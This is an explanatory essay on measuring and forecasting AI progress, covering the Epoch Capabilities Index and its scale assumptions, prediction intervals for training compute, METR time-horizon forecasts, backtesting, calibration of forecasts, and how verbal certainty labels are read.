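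There is no good reason to leave GPT-4 out, since the year without a new record did happen. Epoch AI's earlier analysis also went back to December 2021 and found slow progress before 2024, although Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. There is therefore reasonable evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weaker evidence that reasoning models caused it. Non-reasoning models were already improving quickly from February 2024, and Epoch AI's first estimate dated the change to April, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI says the split is not perfectly clean, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer around the same time.

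By November 2026, the September trend line had reached about 168. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Some of that gap may come from the switch to the Bayesian method a week earlier.

### How a change of scale bends a straight trend

All of these comparisons assume that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, at least in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. The Celsius scale is one, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30.

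The table shows an invented frontier that gains exactly 10 ECI points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 10 points appear in the table as a fourfold increase in that horizon. The last column gives the expected score on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Score on an easy benchmark |
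|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 | 140 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 2 | 150 | 16 hours | 88% |
| 3 | 160 | 64 hours | 95% |

Progress is steady when measured in ECI points. It accelerates when measured in hours, with yearly gains of 3, 12 and 48, and slows when measured in benchmark scores, with yearly gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. All three scales rank the four models the same way, and each can be calculated exactly from the others, so more data would not show which one gives the true shape of progress.

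Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, so words such as "linear" and "accelerating" describe the scale as much as the AI. Time horizons have a natural unit, but treating it as a unit of capability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

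The ECI's spacing comes from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, though no experiment established those values. Lewis considers the exact choice of curve fairly minor, because other reasonable curves would give much the same overall picture. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and any order-preserving transformation of the scores fits equally well.

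People design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Many benchmarks from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Lewis found that the slopes of these newer benchmarks are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The index may have tilted toward what the newer models do best, in which case part of the acceleration comes from the tests. The shortest tasks in METR's suite also come from a different collection than the rest, and Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures could agree about 2024 because they share a flaw. They are also not fully independent, since METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

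Lewis says this explanation is consistent with the data but far from conclusive. One way to test it would be to recompute the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score and see whether the acceleration remains.

### What does not depend on the scale

Using more varied data makes an index's ranking of models more trustworthy, but it does not establish how far apart they are. This weakens an argument by a commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, who says that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than time horizons are because the index draws on far more varied data.

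Many useful claims depend only on how models rank and when they were released, so they hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Switching to another such scale would not change that lag. It also would not change the finding that OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored above GPT-4.5, which came out ten weeks later. Their intervals, 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5, do not overlap.

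Intervals for single scores also carry over to a new scale, because an analyst can convert both ends. An interval for a rate of progress cannot be converted this way if the new scale stretches some parts of the old one more than others. The ratio of 14 points a year to 6 depends on the ECI scale, and the intervals around those figures do not account for the possibility that a different scale is the right one.

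The reply has a limit, because changing the mix of benchmarks can also change the ranking, as the software engineering scores show. Lewis accepts that people can often tell when one gap is much larger than another, even without a proper unit. He compares the present measures to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers based on them disagreed about the spacing of degrees until physicists had a theory of temperature to correct them. Capability research has no such theory yet, and Lewis recommends using specific indicators instead, such as cyberattack incidents and insurance premiums for judging whether AI is a major security risk.

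## From a fitted trend to a forecast

A growth rate and its confidence interval describe past years. A forecast extends the fitted line beyond the last data point, and the line becomes less certain the further it extends. Readers also often want to know about a single future AI model rather than the line.

### The prediction interval

For a log-linear fit, the 90% prediction interval for the logarithm of a new model's training compute at a future time t* is

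a + b × t* ± m × √(σ² + σ²/n + (t* − t̄)² × SE(b)²)

As in the formula for the slope, σ is the scatter of models around the line, n is the number of models, t̄ is their average release date and SE(b) is the standard error of the slope. The multiplier m comes from Student's t distribution and is close to 1.645 in a large sample. Three errors make up the square root:

- the scatter of single models (σ²), which is the same at every date and does not shrink as data accumulate
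- the error in the level of the line (σ²/n), measured at the average release date
- the error in the slope, multiplied by the distance from the average release date

The distance is measured from the middle of the data because the fitted line pivots there. A forecast for one year after the end of a five-year data set is three and a half years from that midpoint.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 40 models spread evenly over five years, with growth of 5× a year and a scatter of 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM). The last two columns give 90% ranges, as factors above or below the forecast.

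| Years after the data end | Scatter (OOM) | Level (OOM) | Slope (OOM) | Trend line | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.15 | Within 1.9× | Within 5.3× |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Within 3.0× | Within 6.7× |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.53 | Within 8.1× | Within 13× |

The scatter of individual models around the trend is the largest source of error until about seven years after the data end, so more data would narrow a short-term forecast only slightly. With 400 models instead of 40, the one-year range for a single model would narrow from 5.3× to 4.6×.

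The interval is for a typical new model, while policy discussions are often about the largest one. If ten models appear in a year and scatter around the line as before, the largest will on average lie 1.5 standard deviations above it, which is a factor of about 4 in this example. The line is therefore too low as a forecast of the year's largest training run.

### Compounding

Small differences in a growth rate become large when they apply year after year. Growth of 4× to 6× a year, the range on Epoch AI's dashboard, becomes 256× to 1,296× after four years, with 625× at the central rate of 5×. The upper end is 1.5 times the lower end after one year, 5 times after four years and 58 times after ten.

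Compounding the two ends of an interval still understates the uncertainty, because it treats the trend line's level at the end of the data as known. The error in the slope has already built up for two and a half years by then. In the 40-model example, compounding gives a four-year range of 1.9× either side of the forecast, while the full formula gives 3.0× for the trend line.

The same uncertainty looks smaller when expressed as a date. A thousandfold increase in compute takes 5.0 years at 4× a year and 3.9 years at 6×, a difference of 13 months. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure when compute will pass a given threshold while being very unsure how much compute there will be in a particular year.

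### Curves that agree about the past

The formula has no term for a change in the growth rate, so the interval is correct only if that rate stays constant. Suppose growth in the 40-model example slows from 5× to 3× a year just as the data end. After four years, compute will have grown 81-fold instead of 625-fold, and more than half of new models will fall below the 90% interval. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit in its 2024 analysis, where it recommends using 4× to 5× a year as a baseline and adjusting it for possible bottlenecks or speed-ups.

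Forecasters often cannot determine from past data which curve to assume. The 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's time horizons fitted four shapes to the growth of AI ability over time. One was a straight line, which means exponential growth in time horizons. A quadratic and a power law bent upward, and the fourth shape leveled off. All four had a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and results) of 0.067, and their scores on held-out data were also close.

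The four curves gave very different forecasts. The curve that levels off almost never reached tasks that take people a month, while the other three must reach them eventually. For tasks that would take people 125 years, at an 80% success rate, the two accelerating curves gave an average date of about April 2031, and the exponential curve gave a date roughly 1.7 years later. The reanalysis concluded that the forecast depends largely on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

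The near-tie in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores measure predictions of task results. The analysis lets each AI model deviate from the growth curve, so a model's results on other tasks largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve the analyst uses. Hiding the newest AI models and predicting their ability would test the curves more directly, as Epoch AI did when it scored eight curves on their predictions for the following six months.

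One of METR's authors replied that the reanalysis had left out data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves seemed unlikely to fit the earlier trend. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. With the older data added to the reanalysis, the four curves still scored about equally, but the older models put a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve followed well. Whether a poor fit to the older models should count against a curve depends on whether growth before the kink is relevant to the future, and according to the reanalysis, it mostly isn't.

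A curve that levels off is especially hard to rule out because an S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential at first. When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At its midpoint it is 50% below, a factor of two, which is only about as large as the uncertainty in a single time-horizon estimate. The ceiling cannot be estimated from early data either, because doubling it and moving the midpoint later changes the early part of the curve very little.

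*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) nevertheless fits an S-shaped model to METR's data and forecasts a plateau in the near future. It models the abilities of base models and the gains from reasoning separately. In the fit, growth in the base component began to slow just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to slow soon. The S-shaped version had by far the lowest error of the three tested. Splitting progress into two components is reasonable, but the forecast depends on a turning point in the reasoning component that had not yet happened. In November 2026, METR still found time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, with no sign of a plateau.

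Forecasting time horizons also requires extrapolating a second curve, which relates a task's length to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length beyond the longest current tasks, which take people about 30 hours. If it rose slowly over some range, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the time horizon, and if it rose steeply, the horizon could stall while ability kept improving. An interval based on today's tasks doesn't account for either possibility.

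### When AI will complete month-long tasks

METR's first paper on time horizons gave an 80% interval for the date when AI would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. Their simplest calculation starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Going from 39 minutes to 167 hours takes eight doublings, and at 218 days per doubling, AI would get there 4.8 years after o1's release.

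The forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting level. Halving o1's horizon would delay the date by one doubling, or 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. METR later found a mistake in its fitting program that had inflated recent horizons, but this would matter little to the forecast because a 20% reduction in the horizon delays the date by about ten weeks.

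Kwa and colleagues then changed the data at random 10,000 times for each source of error and recorded the resulting dates.

| Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Exponential growth continues |
| Results of individual attempts | The growth rate does not change in future |
| Which AI models are in the data | Real work resembles the test tasks |
| Task weights and strength of regularization | |
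| Random noise in human times | |

The combined 80% interval ran from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. The choice of tasks and the variation between attempts contributed most of its width. Kwa and colleagues said that most of their real uncertainty came from factors that the interval held fixed. They said that training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed up growth, while limits on compute could slow it down.

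The original paper also repeated the extrapolation with only the models from 2024 and 2025. This put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028, before the main interval began. The paper expressed little confidence in this extrapolation because it used only six models. The revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), moved the main interval to mid-2028 to mid-2030 and said that the faster trend could bring the date forward to early 2027.

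The evidence since then favors the faster trend. In METR's November 2026 measurements, the best public models reached up to 27 hours, which is 2.6 doublings short of a month. Reaching a month would take nine or ten more months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about a year and a half at seven months per doubling. Either way, it would happen before late 2028, when the original interval began. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a new set of tasks, but the largest error in the 2025 forecast was probably the assumption that growth since 2019 was the right guide.

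### Simulations and scenarios

A forecast can also combine several inputs, such as spending and chip performance, each with its own stated uncertainty. Two studies from spring 2025 used this method to forecast how many AI models will exceed a given amount of training compute. That number matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used a simulation. Each of its 1,000 runs goes through four steps:

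1. Project the total compute used for AI, with growth of about 4.1× a year plus random noise.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Draw the share of training compute that goes to the year's largest model, mostly between 5% and 50%.
4. Divide the rest among smaller models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and count those above the threshold.

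The middle 90% of the runs gave 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP the range was 45 to 148.

A single interval makes the judgments behind it hard to see. The growth rate of 4.1× is a weighted average of two estimates, a historical rate of 6.3× and another researcher's forecast of 3.4×, with the forecast given three times the weight. Kumar and Manning call this weighting subjective. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 90% of draws fall between about 3.3× and 4.9×. The simulation therefore almost never uses 6.3×, even though it is one of the two original estimates. Averaging two estimates that disagree and adding a little noise gives a much narrower distribution than choosing between them at random would. The training shares in step 2 are fixed in the main simulation, though an appendix tests alternatives.

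Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used three scenarios. They differ in how much developers invest in the largest training run, how many notable models appear each year, and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
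| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

Each scenario has its own 80% interval, which covers uncertainty in chip performance per dollar, the length of training runs and the way compute is spread across models. Epoch AI found that the first two hardly affect the result. The spread of compute matters more, and using the pattern of one past year instead of another can change the number of models by up to a factor of two. The interval around the median scenario assumes that investment follows the median path. It leaves out uncertainty about whether the investment boom continues, so it isn't an 80% interval for the actual number of models.

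Unlike the simulation, the scenarios show plainly how the result depends on investment, but they have no probabilities, so the range from 61 to 528 has no stated confidence level. Epoch AI describes the outer two scenarios as plausible extremes. It set them partly by judgment and checked them against forecasts from 13 of its staff. It also halved the aggressive scenario's investment from about $2 trillion because the first version needed too much electricity.

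The two studies used the same database and appeared about a month apart, so comparing them shows how much the method matters.

| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |

The two forecasts nearly agree at first, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's central figure is at the top of the interval from Kumar and Manning's simulation. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario reaches 80 models by the end of 2026, more than twice the simulation's upper end for that date. A policymaker who saw only the simulation would have underestimated how much informed forecasters disagree.

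Both counts are also probably too low for models well below the frontier, because the database covers only notable models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models at 10²³ FLOP, of which 156 were notable. Kumar and Manning suggest that readers can partly protect themselves by looking at the whole interval, but an interval calculated without accounting for a bias will be wide enough to cover it only by luck.

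### Checking a trend against the past

An analyst can test a forecasting method by making a forecast using only the data available in an earlier year, then comparing it with what happened. This is called retrodiction or backtesting.

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as well as to Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4× a year predicted 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model at GPT-4's release in March 2023, and 5× predicted 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, falls between these predictions. But the data used to calculate the growth rates already included GPT-4, as they did Gemini Ultra.

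The growth rates from before GPT-3, roughly 3× to 7× a year, give a fairer test. Extrapolated to December 2023, they predict between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well within that range, but the range spans a factor of 20.

Success with two models is weak evidence that a method's intervals are reliable. Two independent tests would both succeed 81% of the time if the intervals were right 90% of the time, and 25% of the time if they were right only half the time. The GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra forecasts were also not independent, since both began from the same model and covered mostly the same years.

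The choice of starting model also matters. If Epoch AI had started from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of 2017, the same growth rate of 4× a year would have predicted about 10²⁷ FLOP for December 2023, which is twenty times too high. GPT-3 happened to lie close to the later trend. An analyst who picks the start and end points after seeing the data can find a pair that confirms almost any reasonable growth rate.

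Kumar and Manning ran a broader check, comparing their simulation with 24 counts of models from 2020 to 2023. All 24 fell inside the 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence for their later forecasts than they suggest in calling it considerable, because they had fitted the simulation to data from 2017 to 2023, which covers the same years. Four of the 24 intervals also ran from zero to zero, for thresholds that no model had yet reached. The yearly totals above each threshold were cumulative, so a correct forecast one year made a correct forecast the next year more likely.

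Epoch AI tested its own forecasts of model counts by holding back the later data. Forecasts for 2024 were off by 5 models on average when they used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when they used data up to 2019. This is a fairer test, and the errors are small enough to make the method useful. But Epoch AI extrapolated compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and chip prices, so the test did not cover the inputs that differ between the three scenarios. Epoch AI also reported the average error rather than how often the outcome fell inside an interval.

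### Coverage and scored forecasts

Coverage is the share of intervals that turn out to contain the outcome. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time is well calibrated. Measuring coverage takes many forecasts. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals, measured coverage has a standard error of 7 percentage points with 20 independent forecasts and 3 points with 100.

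A set of intervals can be clearly too narrow before anyone knows the outcome. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports the 90% ranges that readers gave for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was about the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, even though readers could have given a range of 0% to 100%, which was certain to contain the result. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

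Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including five of Todd's own that had intervals. Three outcomes were within their intervals or on course to be, and in the other two cases AI improved much faster than forecast. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, but AI had reached 53% a year before that.

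Three out of five is poor coverage but could be bad luck. A forecaster with accurate 90% intervals would get three or fewer right 8% of the time, and one with accurate 80% intervals 26% of the time. The direction of the misses is more informative. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier trend, and often chose a figure halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so related forecasts went wrong together. Surveyed AI researchers were further off. In December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026.

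Short-term forecasts of benchmark scores have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 7 percentage points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. These errors in the median don't measure coverage, because a group can have an accurate median even if nearly every member's interval is too narrow.

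The same survey's revenue forecast illustrates two parts of the prediction-interval formula, error in the starting level and error in growth. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The low starting figure accounts for a factor of 1.4. Forecasters also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the figure they saw, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct one, which accounts for the other factor of 1.4.

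Researchers could score trend intervals in the same way, but they would first have to turn them into forecasts. Nobody observes the true growth rate, so researchers cannot directly check an interval such as 4× to 6× a year, but they can check a prediction interval for the training compute of next year's frontier models. For each past year, they would fit the trend using only data from before that year, calculate prediction intervals for models released one, two and five years later, and count how many of those models fell inside.

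The test should use the database as it stood on the forecast date. Epoch AI notes that models can take years to collect enough citations to count as notable, so today's records for 2020 include models that a forecaster in early 2021 could not have used.

Coverage alone would reward very wide intervals, so a good score must also take account of width. A common choice for 90% intervals is

score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

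A lower score is better. An interval 1 OOM wide that misses by 0.1 OOM scores 3, while one 2 OOM wide that contains the outcome scores 2. An analyst gets the best expected score by giving an interval that they believe the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of falling above.

The number of years of data limits how well an analyst can test forecast intervals against later models. Hundreds of models may fall inside or outside the intervals, but those released in the same year share the same error in the trend, so they are not independent tests. If the first fit uses 2010 through 2014, the years 2015 through 2025 provide eleven separate one-year tests but only two separate five-year tests.

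## Words and judgement ranges attached to trend estimates

When there are only a few separate years to test a trend on, readers depend partly on what the analysts think their calculation has missed. Some analysts express this with a certainty label, such as "Confident" or "Likely", beside the figure. Others give a judgement range, which is the range of values they find believable after weighing everything they know, including evidence they haven't combined in a formula.

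### What a label can add

A calculated interval takes the data, the specification and the purpose of the estimate as given. Analysts usually know more about these than the calculation includes. They may know that many of the recent compute figures came from press reports, or that another reasonable definition of the frontier would have changed the estimate. They may also suspect that readers will apply a trend in software tasks to office work in general. These concerns don't change a bootstrapped interval, but analysts can convey them with a certainty label.

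Suppose p is the probability that the assumptions behind a 90% interval are good enough, and suppose that when they fail, the interval still contains the true value 30% of the time. The overall probability that it contains the true value is then

0.9 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p)

This comes to 87% when p is 95%, so a reader can take the interval almost at face value. It falls to 60% when p is 50%, even though the printed interval would be the same.

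A trend estimate can have a narrow interval and still warrant a weak label. Epoch AI has published 90% intervals of 4× to 6× a year for training compute and 2.8× to 4.4× for algorithmic progress, which are almost equally wide on a logarithmic scale (0.18 and 0.20 orders of magnitude). But the data behind the second estimate barely separate the effect of compute from that of date, and Epoch AI's December 2025 dashboard labeled the first trend "Confident" and the second "Likely". Anson Ho's later review gave an interval of 1.5× to 64× for algorithmic progress, so the label was a better guide to the uncertainty than the width of the earlier interval.

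A wide interval can coherently have a strong certainty label. For notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate was 1.5× to 11.8× a year. An analyst could reasonably be confident in that interval, because its width reflects how short the period is. The label "confident" would then mean that readers can rely on the interval, even though the growth rate is poorly known. Unless the analyst defines the label, readers cannot tell whether it describes the interval or the central figure.

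Researchers sometimes describe an effect as likely even when its interval includes no effect. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks (interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) reported results from a larger experiment begun in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Although both of these intervals include no effect, METR wrote that AI had "likely accelerated" the developers. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

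Both phrases make sense given who took part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. This probably biased the measured speed-up downward, since those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and its time records were unreliable for people running several AI agents at once. The intervals describe only the developers and tasks that remained, so they don't account for these problems. The phrases conveyed that the direction of the effect was more certain than the intervals suggested, and its size less certain.

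A label can also state whose judgement a figure reflects and who has checked it. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if a line of code was still worth as much as before. A note at the top stated that the assumptions and conclusion were Kwa's opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no person other than Kwa had. Readers of the ">2×" estimate need this information, which a confidence interval does not provide.

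### Epoch AI's dashboard from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI launched its dashboard in April 2023 as *Key Trends and Figures in Machine Learning*. In the announcement, Epoch AI said that the figures came with confidence intervals, links to papers and labels for its degree of uncertainty, but it did not define the labels. It thought these details were especially useful for showing which areas needed more investigation and "how much you should trust our findings".

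The June 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* contained two ranges that look alike but mean different things. It equated algorithmic progress with a doubling of compute every 5 to 14 months, which is a 95% confidence interval. It also put growth in training compute at 4–5× a year, which is a rounded summary of estimates for several data sets, each with its own interval.

In December 2025, Epoch AI had labels beside its 90% intervals. The table sets five of them against the dashboard of November 5, 2026.

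| Trend | Label in December 2025 | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Confident | 5× a year |
| Model capabilities (ECI) | Confident | 14 points a year (15.5 in 2025, interval 13 to 18) |
| Chip performance per dollar | Confident | 1.49× a year |
| Total computing power of Nvidia's chips | Likely | Replaced by quarterly sales of AI chips, 2.5× a year |
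| Algorithmic progress | Likely | No figure |

By spring 2026 the dashboard no longer showed labels beside the figures, though it still showed the intervals. In November it showed neither beside the headline figures, and it contained no explanation for the change. Some of the analyses behind the dashboard still include intervals, such as the one that produced the estimate of 14 points a year.

Both trends labelled "Likely" are no longer on the dashboard, while all three labelled "Confident" have successors there. This is consistent with the labels being informative, but five labels are too few to test that. Epoch AI has also changed what it measures. The earlier figure of 15.5 points a year covered all progress since the start of 2024, while the current figure of 14 covers only the period since reasoning models appeared.

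The database's certainty labels have numerical definitions, but these can't be applied to the undefined words attached to trend estimates. In the database, "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3. For growth of 5× a year, that would give a range of 1.7× to 15×, far wider than the 4× to 6× interval that Epoch AI published for that trend.

When a figure has no interval, readers tend to judge its precision by the number of digits. Epoch AI gives the doubling time of training compute as 5.2 months, which looks exact to within a few days, but growth of 4× to 6× a year means a doubling time anywhere from 4.6 to 6.0 months. The figure of 1.49× for chips looks even more precise, but Epoch AI explains that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. This explanation is more informative than the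 label "Likely" would be, because it shows that a constant growth rate describes the data poorly.

### Scales that define their words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for two kinds of uncertainty. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and summarizes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Its likelihood scale translates words into probabilities. Under the panel's 2010 guidance, confidence should not be treated as a probability and is distinct from the statistical confidence in a confidence interval.

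One statement can combine the two scales. In 2021 the IPCC assessed climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, as very likely between 2 °C and 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper one. Some AI estimates also need a separate confidence level for each end of the range. The interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, but METR's tasks were long enough to support only the lower end.

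The American intelligence scale goes back to a misunderstanding. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant odds of about 65–35 in favor, but learned that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixed probabilities for a short list of terms. A 2015 directive for US intelligence agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 203, contains a later version of that list.

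| Scale | "Likely" or "probable" | "Very likely" | Strongest term below certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 63–87% | Not on the scale | "Almost certain", 87–99% |
| IPCC | 66–100% | 90–100% | "Virtually certain", 99–100% |
| US intelligence directive | 55–80% | 80–95% | "Almost certain", 95–99% |

American intelligence analysts would call an event with a 58% chance "likely", but climate scientists using the IPCC's scale would not. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", while the categories in the intelligence directive meet only at their edges.

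The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Epoch AI's trend labels can cause the same confusion, because the dashboard used "Confident" and "Likely" as two steps of one scale, while the IPCC has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. A reader who knows the IPCC's definitions could take "Likely" beside a 90% interval to mean that the probability of the true value being in that interval may be as low as 66%. Another reader could take it as a comment on the data.

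### How readers understand the words

Readers can misinterpret probability phrases even when they have the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probabilities they thought phrases in the IPCC's 2007 report conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others read sentences with a numerical range beside each phrase. Volunteers generally gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table. Including the numerical ranges in the sentences brought their answers closer to the definitions.

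In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. Across the samples, readers again took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, and adding numbers helped. The definitions can also be improved. Emily Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the meanings people already attach to the words, and readers understood these better than the official climate and intelligence scales.

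These experiments tested likelihood words attached to single statements. They provide little evidence about how readers interpret "Confident", because it has no agreed probability to compare their interpretations with. But if readers ignore a definition in front of them, a definition on a separate documentation page will probably influence them even less.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as analysts may fear. It reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as an unemployment total, either on its own, with a numerical range or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. The range made people see the figure as less certain but reduced their trust in it only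 slightly, while the verbal statement reduced trust more.

The results of that study give analysts little reason to omit a numerical range for the sake of credibility, although its verbal statements were vaguer than a well-defined label and a growth rate for training compute is less familiar than an unemployment total.

### Three ranges for progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it "would not be surprised" if the true figure was closer to 1.3× or 3×. For the assessment, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews.

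Part of the evidence is a trend estimate based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the website Globaia, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. The ratio of the two rates is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also gives the spread of results from METR's alternative analyses.

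| Range for the speed-up | What it covers | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× to 2.8× | Statistical uncertainty in the ratio of the two AECI trends | 95% |
| 1.1× to 2.9× | Central estimates from alternative analysis choices | None |
| 1.3× to 3× | METR's judgement of the real speed-up, drawing on all its evidence | None |

The 95% interval applies to only one specification. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4×, which is below that interval but within the judgement range. METR considered two explanations. Anthropic may have trailed other developers in 2025 and made part of its later gain by catching up, in which case 1.4× would be closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4× is too low.

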